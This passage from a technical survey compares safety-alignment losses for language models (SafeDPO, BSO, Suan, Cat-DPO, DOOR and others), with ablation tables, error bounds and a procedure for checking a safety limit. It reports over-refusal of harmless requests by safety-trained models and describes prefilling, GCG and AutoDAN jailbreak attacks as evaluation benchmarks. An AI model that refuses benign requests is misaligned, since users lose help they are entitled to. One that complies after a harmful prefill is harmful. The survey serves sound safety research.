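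To separate the effect of the margin from that of the data rule, they added the margin to three DPO variants that don't swap pairs. One of them, DPO-SAFEBETTER, keeps only the pairs whose preferred response is safe.

| Training pairs | Harmless ratio at Δ = 0, 2, 5, 10 | Helpfulness at Δ = 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, unchanged | 38.6%, 43.8%, 49.5%, 51.6% | 10.00 and 9.18 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 50.5%, 56.0%, 60.5%, 62.1% | 9.04 and 8.82 |
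| Harmlessness labels | 76.8%, 86.3%, 90.1%, 93.9% | 1.04 and 3.43 |
| SafeDPO (Δ = 10 only) | 97.2% | 4.86 |

The cleanest comparison is between SafeDPO and DPO-SAFEBETTER at Δ = 10. If SafeDPO discarded the pairs with two unsafe responses, the two datasets differ only in the swapped pairs. Adding the swapped pairs raised the harmless ratio by 35 points and lowered helpfulness by 4 points. Sampling error on about 800 prompts is less than 2 points for each ratio, so it cannot explain the gain in safety.

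The swapped pairs may be a small share of the data, but their large effect makes sense. In DPO-SAFEBETTER's pairs, whenever a safe response beats an unsafe one, annotators also found it more helpful. Those pairs therefore never train the model to give up some helpfulness for safety, as the swapped pairs do. This is why filtering out bad examples can't replace training against them.

The first row has a similar explanation. When an unsafe response is preferred to a safe one and the pair isn't swapped, the margin term changes sign and adds Δ to the gap. With Δ = 10, the pair's weight at the start of training falls to 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The margin filters out pairs that would train the model to prefer unsafe answers, but doesn't reverse them.

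Training on harmlessness labels with a margin came closest to SafeDPO's safety. These labels always rank safe responses above unsafe ones, as SafeDPO does, which suggests that this ordering, strengthened by the margin, accounts for most of SafeDPO's safety. When both responses are safe, however, SafeDPO still ranks them by helpfulness, which probably explains its higher helpfulness score.

### Margin size and model size

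Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with margins (Δ) of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Even without a margin, its harmless ratio was comparable to those of the other safety methods they tested, and it remained high at every setting. Helpfulness got worse at Δ = 50. They recommend margins between 0 and 10.

They say the stable results agree with the proposition that Δ doesn't change the optimum. The gradient weights offer a simpler explanation. At the start of training, a pair with an unsafe loser has a weight of 0.88 for Δ = 2, 0.993 for Δ = 5 and almost exactly 1 for anything larger. Margins of 5, 10 and 20 therefore produce nearly the same updates until the gap u has grown by several points. Short runs should give similar results even if the optimum did depend on Δ.

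Kim and colleagues suggest that the decline at Δ = 50 occurs because the weight stays near one, so training keeps lowering the probability of unsafe text however unlikely it already is. Rafailov and colleagues had found that this kind of training can make a model's text degenerate. But the weight is also near one for much of the run at Δ = 10, so the explanation holds only if u had grown large enough for the weight to fall at the smaller margin. *BSO* provides some outside support because, on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a penalty that plays the role of Δ worked best at 30, and results worsened at 40 and above. However, the weights its loss gives to pairs keep growing with the penalty, so it should be more sensitive to large values.

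SafeDPO's safety results held across five reference models, all trained with the same settings:

| Reference model | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 96.4% | 4.40 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 95.5% | 4.43 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 97.2% | 4.86 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 97.9% | 4.29 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 97.0% | 7.60 |

The harmless ratio shows no clear trend with size. Elsewhere the paper gives 96.9% for the 7B model, a difference of three responses out of 798. Three training runs of the 7B model with different seeds agreed closely, with an average cost of −6.2 and a standard error of 0.1. The table omits the other reference models' harmless ratios before training, so readers can't tell from it how much SafeDPO improved each one. All five models were trained on the same dataset, and its test prompts resemble the training prompts. The 7B model refuses benign prompts that sound dangerous more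 often than the alternatives, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

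## Other ways to set the safety margin in the loss

SafeDPO requires the same extra margin Δ between every safe response and every unsafe one, and the developer sets Δ by hand. Other losses derive the margin from a penalty on unsafe responses, or vary it by harm category or training example. One of them, Suan, reverses the margin's sign.

### BSO: matching preference ratios

*BSO* calls SafeDPO's margin a heuristic and derives a term of the same form from the training objective. The score it maximizes is the reward minus a fixed penalty P for unsafe responses, less the usual KL penalty. Let h be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Let y_w be the response that annotators found more helpful, and let u = β(ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)), where ρ is again the log ratio of the trained policy to the reference model. For the best policy,

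r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = u + P(h_w − h_l).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that an annotator would have picked the other response are the exponential of minus this reward gap. A policy is therefore optimal if, for every pair, the ratio

R = exp( −u − P(h_w − h_l) )

equals those odds. Statisticians call this kind of problem density ratio matching.

To measure the mismatch, BSO uses a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function f, the divergence between a and b is f(a) − f(b) − f′(b)(a − b), which is zero only when a = b. The true odds are unknown, but they drop out of the average. Multiplying by the odds has the same effect as exchanging winner and loser, which turns R into 1/R. Apart from a constant, the loss for a pair is

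f′(R) R − f(R) − f′(1/R).

Every choice of f gives a different loss with the same optimum. With f(R) = ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)], the loss becomes log(1 + R), or

−log σ( u + P(h_w − h_l) ).

This is SafeDPO's loss with P as the margin. When P = 0, it is DPO's loss. It also has the form of MODPO's loss, with the unsafe label as the cost and P as the multiplier.

In the running example, P = 1.98 gives A a probability of one third, which is the same policy that a limit of zero on the average cost produces. The match is exact because the example has only two cost values, so the unsafe label determines the cost. In general, P is a fixed multiplier that the developer has to choose.

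The derivation assumes the original helpfulness labels, but BSO trains on edited ones. It follows SafeDPO's rule of swapping some pairs and discarding others, because large penalties make the loss numerically unstable. After the swap, exact training drives A's probability to zero whatever the value of P, as with SafeDPO's margin. The derivation therefore justifies the margin for the original labels, which neither method uses, and in the SafeDPO ablations the margin was far less effective with those labels.

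What distinguishes BSO from SafeDPO is the choice of f, which determines how hard each pair pushes on the policy. SafeDPO's logistic loss never gives a pair a weight above one. BSO prefers a function called the scaled Basu's power divergence, whose weight is (R^(1+a) + R^(−a))/4 and keeps growing with R. The exponent a controls how fast. At the start of training, u is zero and the weights are:

| Pair | Logistic weight | BSO weight, a = 0.2 |
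|---|---|---|
| Both responses safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe winner, unsafe loser, P = 5 | 0.99 | 101 |
| Safe winner, unsafe loser, P = 10 | 1.00 | 41,000 |
| Safe winner, unsafe loser, P = 30 | 1.00 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

BSO's main runs use the last setting. They cap the length of the gradient, which keeps the updates small but doesn't change the relative weight of the pairs. If the code follows the published formula, one mixed pair in a batch of 16 outweighs all the pairs that teach helpfulness until u comes close to 30. Much of the trained model's helpfulness may then come from the instruction-tuned model that training started from.

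The ablations fit this reading. Results worsened once P reached 40 with a = 0.2, and collapsed once a reached 0.6 with P = 30. Both settings give P(1 + a) = 48 and a weight of about 2 × 10²⁰. The optimizer squares gradients, and 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸. *BSO* attributes the decline to too much emphasis on safety, but numerical overflow could also explain it.

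BSO reports higher helpfulness and a higher harmless ratio than Safe RLHF, SACPO, SafeDPO and plain supervised fine-tuning, on models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters trained with PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. DeepSeek-V4, used as a judge, also ranked BSO first on both criteria for the larger model. The safety advantage may be small, since the paper describes BSO at its best setting as only slightly more harmless than SafeDPO in the ablation on the smaller model.

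### BFPO: one target for both labels

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (BFPO, 2024) combines a pair's helpfulness ranking and safety labels into a single supervised target. Such a target can specify both which response should be preferred and how large the gap between the two should be.

A made-up target can be impossible to meet. Suppose the loss is squared, and the target gap is 1 between two safe responses and 3 between a safe response and an unsafe one. In the running example, B should then lead C by 1, and both should lead A by 3. No policy can do this, because if B leads C by 1 and C leads A by 3, B leads A by 4. With the three pairs weighted equally, the best compromise has B leading C by 0.67 and A by 3.33, and C leading A by 2.67. It gives A a probability of 4% at β = 1. The chosen numbers thus set the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, much as a multiplier would.

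### Suan: starting from the gradient

*Suan* objects to deriving a loss from an optimal policy, because training rarely converges and the size and direction of each update therefore matter more than the final solution. It criticizes DPO-style losses for poorly controlling drift from the reference model, which can make even the preferred responses less likely, and for producing models that refuse too many harmless requests. It also faults DPO for giving a pair of very unlikely responses the same weight as a pair of likely ones.

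The proposed loss has two parts. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the rejected one, it is

−log σ( log π_θ(y⁺ | x) − log π_θ(y⁻ | x) + τ ) + β [ log cosh( ρ(y⁺)/2 ) + log cosh( ρ(y⁻)/2 ) ].

The first part pushes the two responses apart. SafeDPO subtracts its margin from the gap, which keeps the push strong for longer, while Suan adds τ, which makes the push fade earlier. The second part pulls each response's probability back toward its value under the reference model, whether it has risen or fallen. The pull is never stronger than β/2, so it can't dominate training.

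The only proof in *Suan* shows that the two chosen gradients come from these two formulas. It doesn't show that the resulting policy is optimal for any stated objective or that it meets a safety limit. The loss also keeps one of the flaws it was meant to correct. Its preference weight depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so two very unlikely responses can get as much weight as two likely ones.

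The pull toward the reference model gives the loss a finite optimum. If the running example had only A and B, with reference probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and B won every comparison, DPO and SafeDPO would drive A's probability to zero if training never ended. With Suan's recommended τ = 1 and β = 0.1, A keeps a probability of 9%, and with β = 1 it keeps 33%.

The experiments show the same pattern. Eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters first learned to follow instructions and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Averaged over the eight, the results were:

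| Method | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, 1–5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Suan refuses about as few harmless requests as IPO does and stops far more attacks. But attacks succeeded more often against Suan than against SafeDPO in all 32 combinations of model and safety benchmark. Some of the safest-looking models produced badly degraded text, which makes a low attack success rate less meaningful.

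The comparison also favors Suan somewhat. The baselines used their published default settings, while Suan's τ and β came from tests on Llama 3.1 that included three of the benchmarks in the final results. The choice of τ probably matters little, because helpfulness varied by only 0.09 points across the five values tested, less than the 0.14 points between two reported scores for the same setting. The large difference in refusals is harder to explain by tuning, because it appears on all eight models.

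### Cat-DPO: a margin for each harm category

A model can meet an overall safety target and still fail often in a few harm categories. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate safety constraint and margin for each category. A category's margin grows while the model gives unsafe responses in it, and shrinks once the model has improved enough.

The simplest update with this behavior is

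new margin = old margin + step size × (unsafe rate − target rate),

with a floor at zero. For illustration, suppose that 90% of harmful prompts concern fraud and 10% concern self-harm. The target is 5% in each category, the step size is 20 and both margins start at 5. With invented unsafe rates, three updates might look like this:

| Update | Fraud: unsafe rate | Fraud: new margin | Self-harm: unsafe rate | Self-harm: new margin | Overall unsafe rate |
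|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.4 | 20% | 8.0 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 3% | 4.0 | 10% | 9.0 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 4% | 3.8 | 4% | 8.8 | 4.0% |

The overall unsafe rate is below 5% from the start, so a single adaptive margin would shrink immediately, even though one in five self-harm answers is unsafe. Separate margins loosen the requirement for fraud and tighten it for self-harm, but the unsafe rate for each category is a noisier measurement. With 50 test prompts in a category, an unsafe rate of 5% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the margin for a rare category may move mostly by chance.

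How much a larger margin helps depends on the labels. If the annotators' helpfulness labels are left unedited, BSO's derivation applies and each margin acts as a multiplier for its category. If the labels are edited so that safe responses always win, the margin doesn't change the ideal policy. With a logistic loss, raising it from 5 to 9 in that case also hardly changes the first updates.

Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six preference-learning methods on two language models. They report better average helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories.

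### A multiplier for each training example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) constrains every training example. It uses supervised fine-tuning and needs no preference pairs. The data are harmless requests with good answers, harmful requests, and a refusal text. Training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on the harmless requests. The probability of the refusal text must stay above one threshold for each harmful request and below another for each harmless request.

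Each example i has its own multiplier, which in the simplest form changes by

λ_i,new = max(0, λ_i + step size × violation_i).

The violation is negative when the example more than meets its constraint. Suppose the model must refuse each of two harmful requests with a probability of at least 90%, and currently refuses one 99% of the time and the other 81%. The average is 90%, so a constraint on the average is satisfied and its single multiplier stops rising. With a separate multiplier for each request, the first falls toward zero and the second keeps rising, so training concentrates on the request that the model still answers too often.

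Hounie and colleagues also add a squared penalty on violations, a technique called the augmented Lagrangian. This helps because the ordinary Lagrangian may not lead to the constrained solution when the objective is not convex in the network's weights.

A mislabeled or unusually hard example could push its multiplier very high and distort the rest of the model. A relaxed version therefore lets each example exceed its limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. The examples with the largest multipliers can exceed their limits the most. The developer sets the penalty weight, and a higher weight brings the solution closer to the strict one.

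In the safety experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 long instruction examples and 12,000 safety examples from BeaverTails. On held-out data, the average violation among the worst 5% of examples was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for an average constraint. They also measured the share of harmless responses on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and the drift from the reference model on ordinary requests:

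| Method | Drift (KL) | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on each example | 0.2 | 96% |
| Relaxed, higher price | 0.12 | 77% |
| Relaxed, lower price | 0.087 | 60% |
| Average constraint, two tolerances | 0.37 and 5 | 53% and 78% |
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 1 | 47% |

The SafeDPO figure is weak evidence. Its reported spread is 30 points, and SafeDPO's own experiments reached 97% with the same dataset and cost model, so the baseline probably didn't train well here.

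The comparison with average constraints is more informative, but the low drift under per-example constraints needs an explanation. Any policy that meets a limit on every example also meets it on average, so exact training with the average constraint should drift no more than exact training with the stricter one. Hounie and colleagues suggest that a single multiplier penalizes some inputs too much, but at equal tolerances, easier optimization or better generalization must account for at least part of the gain.

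The multipliers exist only for training examples, so safety on a new harmful request depends on how well the model generalizes. Hounie and colleagues leave a bound on this generalization for future work.

### Different optimal policies

BSO, BFPO, Cat-DPO and Hounie and colleagues' method all build the safety requirement into training on stored data, as SafeDPO does, and Suan gets it from the preference labels alone. But they don't aim at the same policy. In the running example, with β = 1 except for Suan, the probability of the unsafe answer A under exact training would be:

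| Loss | Probability of A | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| BSO, original helpfulness labels | 33% at P = 1.98, 2.4% at P = 5 | The penalty |
| BSO or SafeDPO, edited labels | 0 | The rule that safe responses always win |
| Suan, with only A and B available | 9% | τ and β = 0.1 |
| Refusal probability of at least 90% | At most 10% | The threshold |

Cat-DPO has no single value here, because its answer depends on the limit for the category and on the other prompts in it.

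The losses also differ in how they treat B, the helpful and safe answer. SafeDPO and BSO train the model to prefer B to the refusal C, because annotators do. A minimum refusal probability of 90% leaves at most 10% for A and B together, and the constraint doesn't distinguish between them. On a prompt that has a safe and useful answer, such as a question about the legal risks of smuggling, that constraint would train the model to refuse.

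## Why trained models can miss the solution the formulas give

The solutions in the running example assume exact scores, training that reaches the optimum, and a policy that can be any distribution. None of these conditions holds for real models, so a developer who correctly computes λ = 0.66 for a limit of zero can still end up with a model above the limit. Three groups have proved bounds on how far a model can exceed the limit when the scores contain errors. None of the bounds applies to a network that can't represent the ideal policy.

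### Bounds on the excess cost

If a policy meets the limit according to an estimated cost, its true average cost exceeds the limit by at most the estimate's average error on the policy's own responses. The developer doesn't know this error because the data came from other models, so each proof replaces it with a quantity that can be bounded using the data.

The bound that Huang and colleagues introduced with PeCAN is ε (1 + √M) / √2, where ε is the error of the safety scores on the reference model's responses and M grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. M is at least exp(KL), so at a KL divergence of 4.9 the bound is at least 8.9ε, or 1.8 points when ε = 0.2. At a divergence of 10, it is at least 106ε, or 21 points for the same ε.

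Wachi and colleagues start from limits e_r and e_c on the reward and cost errors for each response, which shrink as the data cover that response better. For SACPO, they prove

excess ≤ E[ e_c exp( (2/β) ( e_r + λ* e_c + |λ* − λ̂| B ) ) ],

where λ* is the correct multiplier, λ̂ is the one the developer used, B limits the size of the scores, and the average is over the correct policy's responses. The bound grows exponentially with the estimation errors divided by β. For β = 0.1, λ* = 1 and an exact multiplier, errors of 0.05 in both scores give a bound of 0.37, and errors of 0.2 give about 600. If B = 2, an error of 0.1 in the multiplier makes either figure 55 times larger.

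Much of this growth comes from the proof. The theorem assumes that the policy meets the limit on the estimated scores, so the excess is at most the average of e_c over the trained policy's responses. The exponential appears when the proof converts this into an average over the correct policy's responses. That step is also why the bound grows as much when the multiplier is too high as when it is too low, although a higher multiplier makes the policy safer.

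The companion bound on lost helpfulness has a different flaw, which is that it can be positive even when no helpfulness is lost. In the running example, it is λ*B ≈ 1.32 with exact scores and the exact multiplier, although the loss is then zero.

For PD-DPO, Du and colleagues prove that the excess is of the order of

(C_max / (ρ√K)) ( (λ₁ − 2ρ)²/λ₁ + λ₁ ) + cost-estimation error + coverage error.

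The first term comes from the limited number of rounds, K, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The second shrinks as annotators judge more responses and judge each one more often. The third depends on how well the stored preference pairs cover the responses of the correct policy and the trained policies.

In the running example, with ρ = 2.69, a starting multiplier of 1 and 16 rounds, the first term is 3.75, ignoring any hidden constant. The largest possible excess is 2, so the bound rules nothing out. With the best starting multiplier, about 3.8, the term falls to 0.1 after roughly 1,100 rounds, and each round is a training run.

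Du and colleagues conclude that the excess can come arbitrarily close to zero with enough data and broad coverage. This doesn't follow from the bound as they state it, because the coverage error measures uncertainty about each response's own cost, and comparisons determine only differences between costs. Even with unlimited comparisons of A, B and C, the coverage terms for cost add up to at least 2.3. A version of the bound based on differences would probably fix this, since the trained policy depends only on differences.

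### The objections to the earlier bounds

Du and colleagues criticize both earlier results. They object that it is hard to verify Huang and colleagues' assumption that the true optimal policy meets the limit under the estimated cost. The PeCAN example showed that this assumption can fail, but only the bound on the objective depends on it. The bound on excess cost requires only that the trained policy meets the limit under the estimated cost, which the algorithm enforces.

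They object that the gap between λ̂ and λ* in SACPO can be unbounded, but Wachi and colleagues prove that λ* lies between zero and a known ceiling, and they require λ̂ to lie in the same range. In the running example, the gap is at most 2.69. A gap of that size still multiplies the bound by about 47,000 at β = 1, so the bound has little practical value, as the objection suggests. PD-DPO also requires a ceiling of the same kind, ρ, to be known in advance.

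### When the network can't represent the ideal policy

All three bounds assume the policy can be any distribution. But a network's weights each affect many prompts and responses at once, and a parameter-efficient method such as LoRA restricts the possible changes further. As a result, the multiplier that is correct for the ideal policy can be wrong for the network.

Suppose the network in the running example can change only how often it refuses, so it still gives A and B in the reference model's ratio of 5 to 3. If it trains with the ideal multiplier, 0.66, it gives A 53% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.60. This is higher than the reference model's 0.50, even though the multiplier was calculated exactly. The network can't shift probability from A to B, so it has to refuse more often to meet the limit, which reduces helpfulness more than that shift would. Meeting the limit this way requires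 a multiplier of 1.53.

The developer can find this value by measuring the trained network and adjusting λ. With a step size of 1, the rounds are:

| Round | λ | Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.534 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.409 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.346 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 0.335 | 0.87 | 0.005 |

The adjustment fixes the excess cost but can't recover the lost helpfulness. The ideal policy has an expected reward of 1.20 at the same limit, and this network can't get above 0.87.

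Zhang and colleagues propose such a loop in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. Their method, CAID, works much like C-DPO's loop: it trains the network at the current λ, measures the slack on fresh responses and adjusts λ, so it has the same drawbacks. What the paper adds is an analysis of the network's limitations. Let ν measure how far the closest policy the network can represent may be from an arbitrary one. Zhang and colleagues prove that

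error in the objective and in the constraint = O(√ν),

provided that the dual function is strongly convex. The square root makes this a slow guarantee, since reducing the bound tenfold requires a network that is a hundred times closer to the ideal policies.

The one-shot method has a bound of the same order, so the theory doesn't show that iterating is better. The evidence for iterating comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who tested safety requirements from 3 to 9 and report that the iterative version did better.

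That advantage may come mostly from a better estimate of λ rather than from representation. The one-shot estimate becomes unreliable when the requirement is strict and the reference model rarely gives safe responses. CAID avoids this by sampling from the trained network. At looser requirements, the one-shot estimate needs less correction. In the MoCAN experiments, the trained models' safety was within about 0.2 points of the prediction at both ends of the range, from −1.4 to 5.4.

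### Probability that moves outside the data

An offline loss depends only on the probabilities of stored responses. A policy can therefore fit the stored pairs well while its own answers get worse. Suppose the running example has a fourth answer, D, which is unsafe with a cost of 2, is absent from the data and has almost no probability under the reference model. With B always preferred to A and β = 1, two very different policies have the same loss:

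| | Reference | Probability moves to D | Probability moves to B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful, unsafe | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| B: helpful, safe | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
| C: refusal | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.475 |
| D: unsafe, not in the data | about 0 | 0.625 | about 0 |
| DPO loss for B over A | 0.69 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Expected cost | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.78 |

In both policies, the ratio of B to A is ten times what it was in the reference model, and the loss depends only on that ratio. A KL penalty over all responses would be very large for the first policy, but a loss on A and B alone doesn't include D. The first policy also makes the preferred answer, B, half as likely.

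Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace this problem to DPO's gradient. As in SafeDPO's loss with no margin, a pair's weight falls as the gap between the safe and harmful responses' log ratios grows, whether the safe response has become more likely or the harmful one less likely. With β = 0.5, as in their experiments, the weight drops below 1% once the gap reaches 10. Training then barely raises the safe response's probability, even if that response is still unlikely. The same updates can also make texts outside the data more likely, because all texts share the network's parameters.

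Their alternative, DOOR, has a separate loss for each goal. Ordinary supervised training makes refusals more likely, and a second loss makes harmful responses less likely relative to the reference model. The supervised loss keeps raising the probability of the refusal until it is nearly certain. Some training examples also begin with the first words of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway and refuse. A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing.

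They tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, using two kinds of harmful-request data for training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. GCG and AutoDAN search for text to add to the prompt. The first four columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Method | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Refusals on XSTest |
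|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| Supervised refusal training | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

DPO is clearly worse than supervised training at resisting prefilling attacks, but the two are about equal against GCG and AutoDAN, so DPO's weakness is mostly in how the model continues a response after a harmful opening. Zhao and colleagues found that, after such an opening, the DPO model gave safe tokens a lower probability than the original model did. DPO had mainly changed the first few tokens of a response.

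A developer who limits average cost can easily miss this failure. A model that refuses in its first few words has a low cost on ordinary test prompts, and the average doesn't include the answers it would give if an attacker wrote the opening words instead. The models in these experiments were trained to refuse without a numerical limit, so the results show how DPO can fail but not how often a constrained model exceeds its limit.

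### Fitting labels that are almost certain

Overfitting adds to the problem because, as with C-DPO's fixed winners, no finite score gap fits unanimous labels, and safety labels are often unanimous. If ten annotators judge which of A and B is more harmful, all ten agree in 62% of cases. Even with 50 comparisons, the labels are unanimous 9% of the time. A stored pair of long responses usually has far fewer comparisons, and a single label is always unanimous. The multiplier then loses its meaning, since it was meant to balance gaps of known size.

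The DOOR experiments suggest that the damage appears first in general ability. Zhao and colleagues trained every model for ten passes through the data. On Gemma-2-2B, most of the gain in resistance to prefilling attacks came in the first pass, and most methods reached their best combination of safety and ability within three. Further training hurt DPO more than the supervised methods. The DPO model's final accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was 47.8%, compared with 53.6% for the original model and 50.4% for DOOR.

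More training passes often made unnecessary refusals rarer, even as some other measures got worse. A developer who stops early to protect general ability may therefore get a model that refuses more than it needs to. Stopping early also leaves the policy further from the optimum that the formulas assume.

### Evidence on training stability

Several offline papers justify their methods by saying that primal-dual reinforcement learning, as in Safe RLHF, is unstable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives this claim a theoretical basis, with an example in which the ordinary alternating method oscillates and never converges. An "optimistic" version, which uses the latest change to predict the next one, does converge.

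Suppose that, in the running example, each round moves the policy only a small step toward the optimum for the current λ and simultaneously updates λ using the old policy's cost. Near the solution, the policy and λ converge only if the step size for λ is below β/2, which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. Larger steps risk such oscillation, because λ keeps rising after the policy is safe enough, then keeps falling after the policy has become too harmful, and the swings grow.

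If the λ update instead uses the cost of the updated policy, small steps converge for any positive β because the KL penalty damps the oscillation. Without the penalty, they circle around the solution. Safe RLHF has a KL penalty and updates λ after the policy, so the theory shows that it could oscillate under bad settings, but not that it usually does.

The theory also applies to offline methods that update λ in a loop, such as C-DPO, CAID and the full PD-DPO algorithm. They are less prone to this oscillation because they train the policy fully before each update, but too large a step in λ still prevents convergence. Only methods that fix λ before the final training run, such as MoCAN and PeCAN, or have no multiplier, such as SafeDPO, avoid the problem entirely.

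Reported training curves add little evidence on this question. In the C-DPO and PD-DPO experiments, λ behaved as intended. Huang and colleagues show that their search for λ converges quickly, but that search uses stored scores and doesn't train a language model. Its smooth curve therefore doesn't show whether the DPO run that follows is stable.

Much of the rest is assertion. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim of instability. Wachi and colleagues blame noisy evaluations of the policy, which is plausible, but noise affects any method that measures a trained model to update λ. *L3Ms (2024)*, a paper on fine-tuning under constraints, reports that learning the multipliers was "extremely sensitive to the choice of the learning rate" in the researchers' experience, which is useful testimony but not a measurement.

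Repeated runs with different random seeds would be the most direct evidence, but the few that exist give conflicting results. Kim and colleagues' three SafeDPO runs gave similar results, while Hounie and colleagues' SafeDPO baseline varied widely between runs. Huang and colleagues' intervals for MoCAN come from resampling test responses, so they don't include variation between training runs.

Offline training with a fixed λ has fewer components than Safe RLHF, which is a good reason to expect steadier runs. Whether the final models vary less is an open question. Answering it would require training each method with several seeds on the same data and reporting the spread in reward and cost.

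## Checking that a trained model meets its safety limit

To check that a model meets its limit, a developer has to sample the finished model and measure the cost of its responses. A low loss on stored pairs or a correctly computed multiplier is not enough to show this.

### The steps of a check

1. Set aside prompts that played no part in training, in finding λ or in choosing between models. Fix the limit, the cost model and the acceptable error rate, say 5%.
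2. Sample responses to these prompts from the final model, with the settings it will have in use.
3. Score the responses and average the costs for each prompt.
4. Compute an upper bound on the expected cost, m + 1.645 s/√n, where n is the number of prompts and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt averages.
5. Accept the model if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise the check has not established that the limit holds, though the model may still meet it.

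A model above the limit passes at most about 5% of the time.

C-DPO shows why the prompts must be new. Liu and colleagues selected policies using costs measured on four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts. A policy with a true cost of 0.2 and C-DPO's spread of scores would have a measured cost below zero 22% to 35% of the time, depending on how similar its four responses to a prompt are. The selection rule favors these policies because they tend to have high rewards. Liu and colleagues took their final measurement on prompts from the BeaverTails test set, which avoids this bias. But they trained the reference model on "the entire" BeaverTails dataset, and if that includes the test set, the prompts were not new to the model.

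The sampling settings matter because they change the policy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against lowering the sampling temperature to get less noisy scores. In the running example, the policy at λ = 0.66 gives B 53% of the time and has an expected cost of zero. At temperature zero, it would always give B, and its measured cost would be −1. The MoCAN evaluation used a temperature of 1 but cut off roughly the least likely 10% of probability at each token, so its results apply to a model deployed with the same cutoff.

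The bound uses prompt averages because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Miller shows that treating them as independent gives the wrong standard error, usually one that is too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for this kind of analysis, cites Miller's finding that corrected standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. That ratio comes from reading tests in which many questions share a passage. With five responses per prompt, the ratio is at most √5, or about 2.2.

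### C-DPO's narrow pass

Liu and colleagues report a cost of −0.58 ± 16.70 for the model they selected, based on five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They don't define the ± and refer to "variances", but it must be a standard deviation. The reference model's cost is 10.63 ± 19.72. If 19.72 were a variance and the costs were roughly normal, 99% of that model's responses would be unsafe, but Liu and colleagues chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers. If 16.70 were a standard error, individual costs would have to vary by hundreds of points.

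The verdict then depends on how strongly the costs of responses to the same prompt correlate:

| Correlation | Standard error | Upper bound on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all responses independent) | 0.17 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.10 |
| 1 (same cost for all five responses) | 0.37 | +0.03 |

The model meets the limit of zero with 95% confidence if the correlation between answers to the same prompt is below 0.86. The correlation is probably lower than that for five answers sampled at temperature 1, so the model would probably pass, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Sampling one response to each of 10,000 independent prompts would have given the bound of −0.31 regardless of the correlation.

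A model that passes this check could still give unsafe responses about half the time. If C-DPO's costs are normally distributed with a mean of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, 49% of its responses have a cost above zero, which makes them unsafe. Kim and colleagues report a similar result with other models and another cost model. Their models with average costs between 0.2 and 0.4 gave safe responses 48% to 52% of the time. With the same standard deviation, C-DPO's average cost would have to be about −27 for only 5% of its responses to be unsafe.

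Average cost can also rank models differently from the share of unsafe responses. Using the first-round cost model from Safe RLHF, Kim and colleagues measured a lower average cost for Safe RLHF (−11.8) than for SafeDPO (−7.7), but Safe RLHF had more unsafe responses (8.8% compared with 4%). A developer who cares about the share of unsafe responses should set the limit on that share and test whether the model meets it.

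### Predicted and measured safety

The most direct test of the theory comes from Huang and colleagues. They compared the eight required improvements for which they had computed λ with the improvements that the trained MoCAN models showed on test prompts, with two responses to each:

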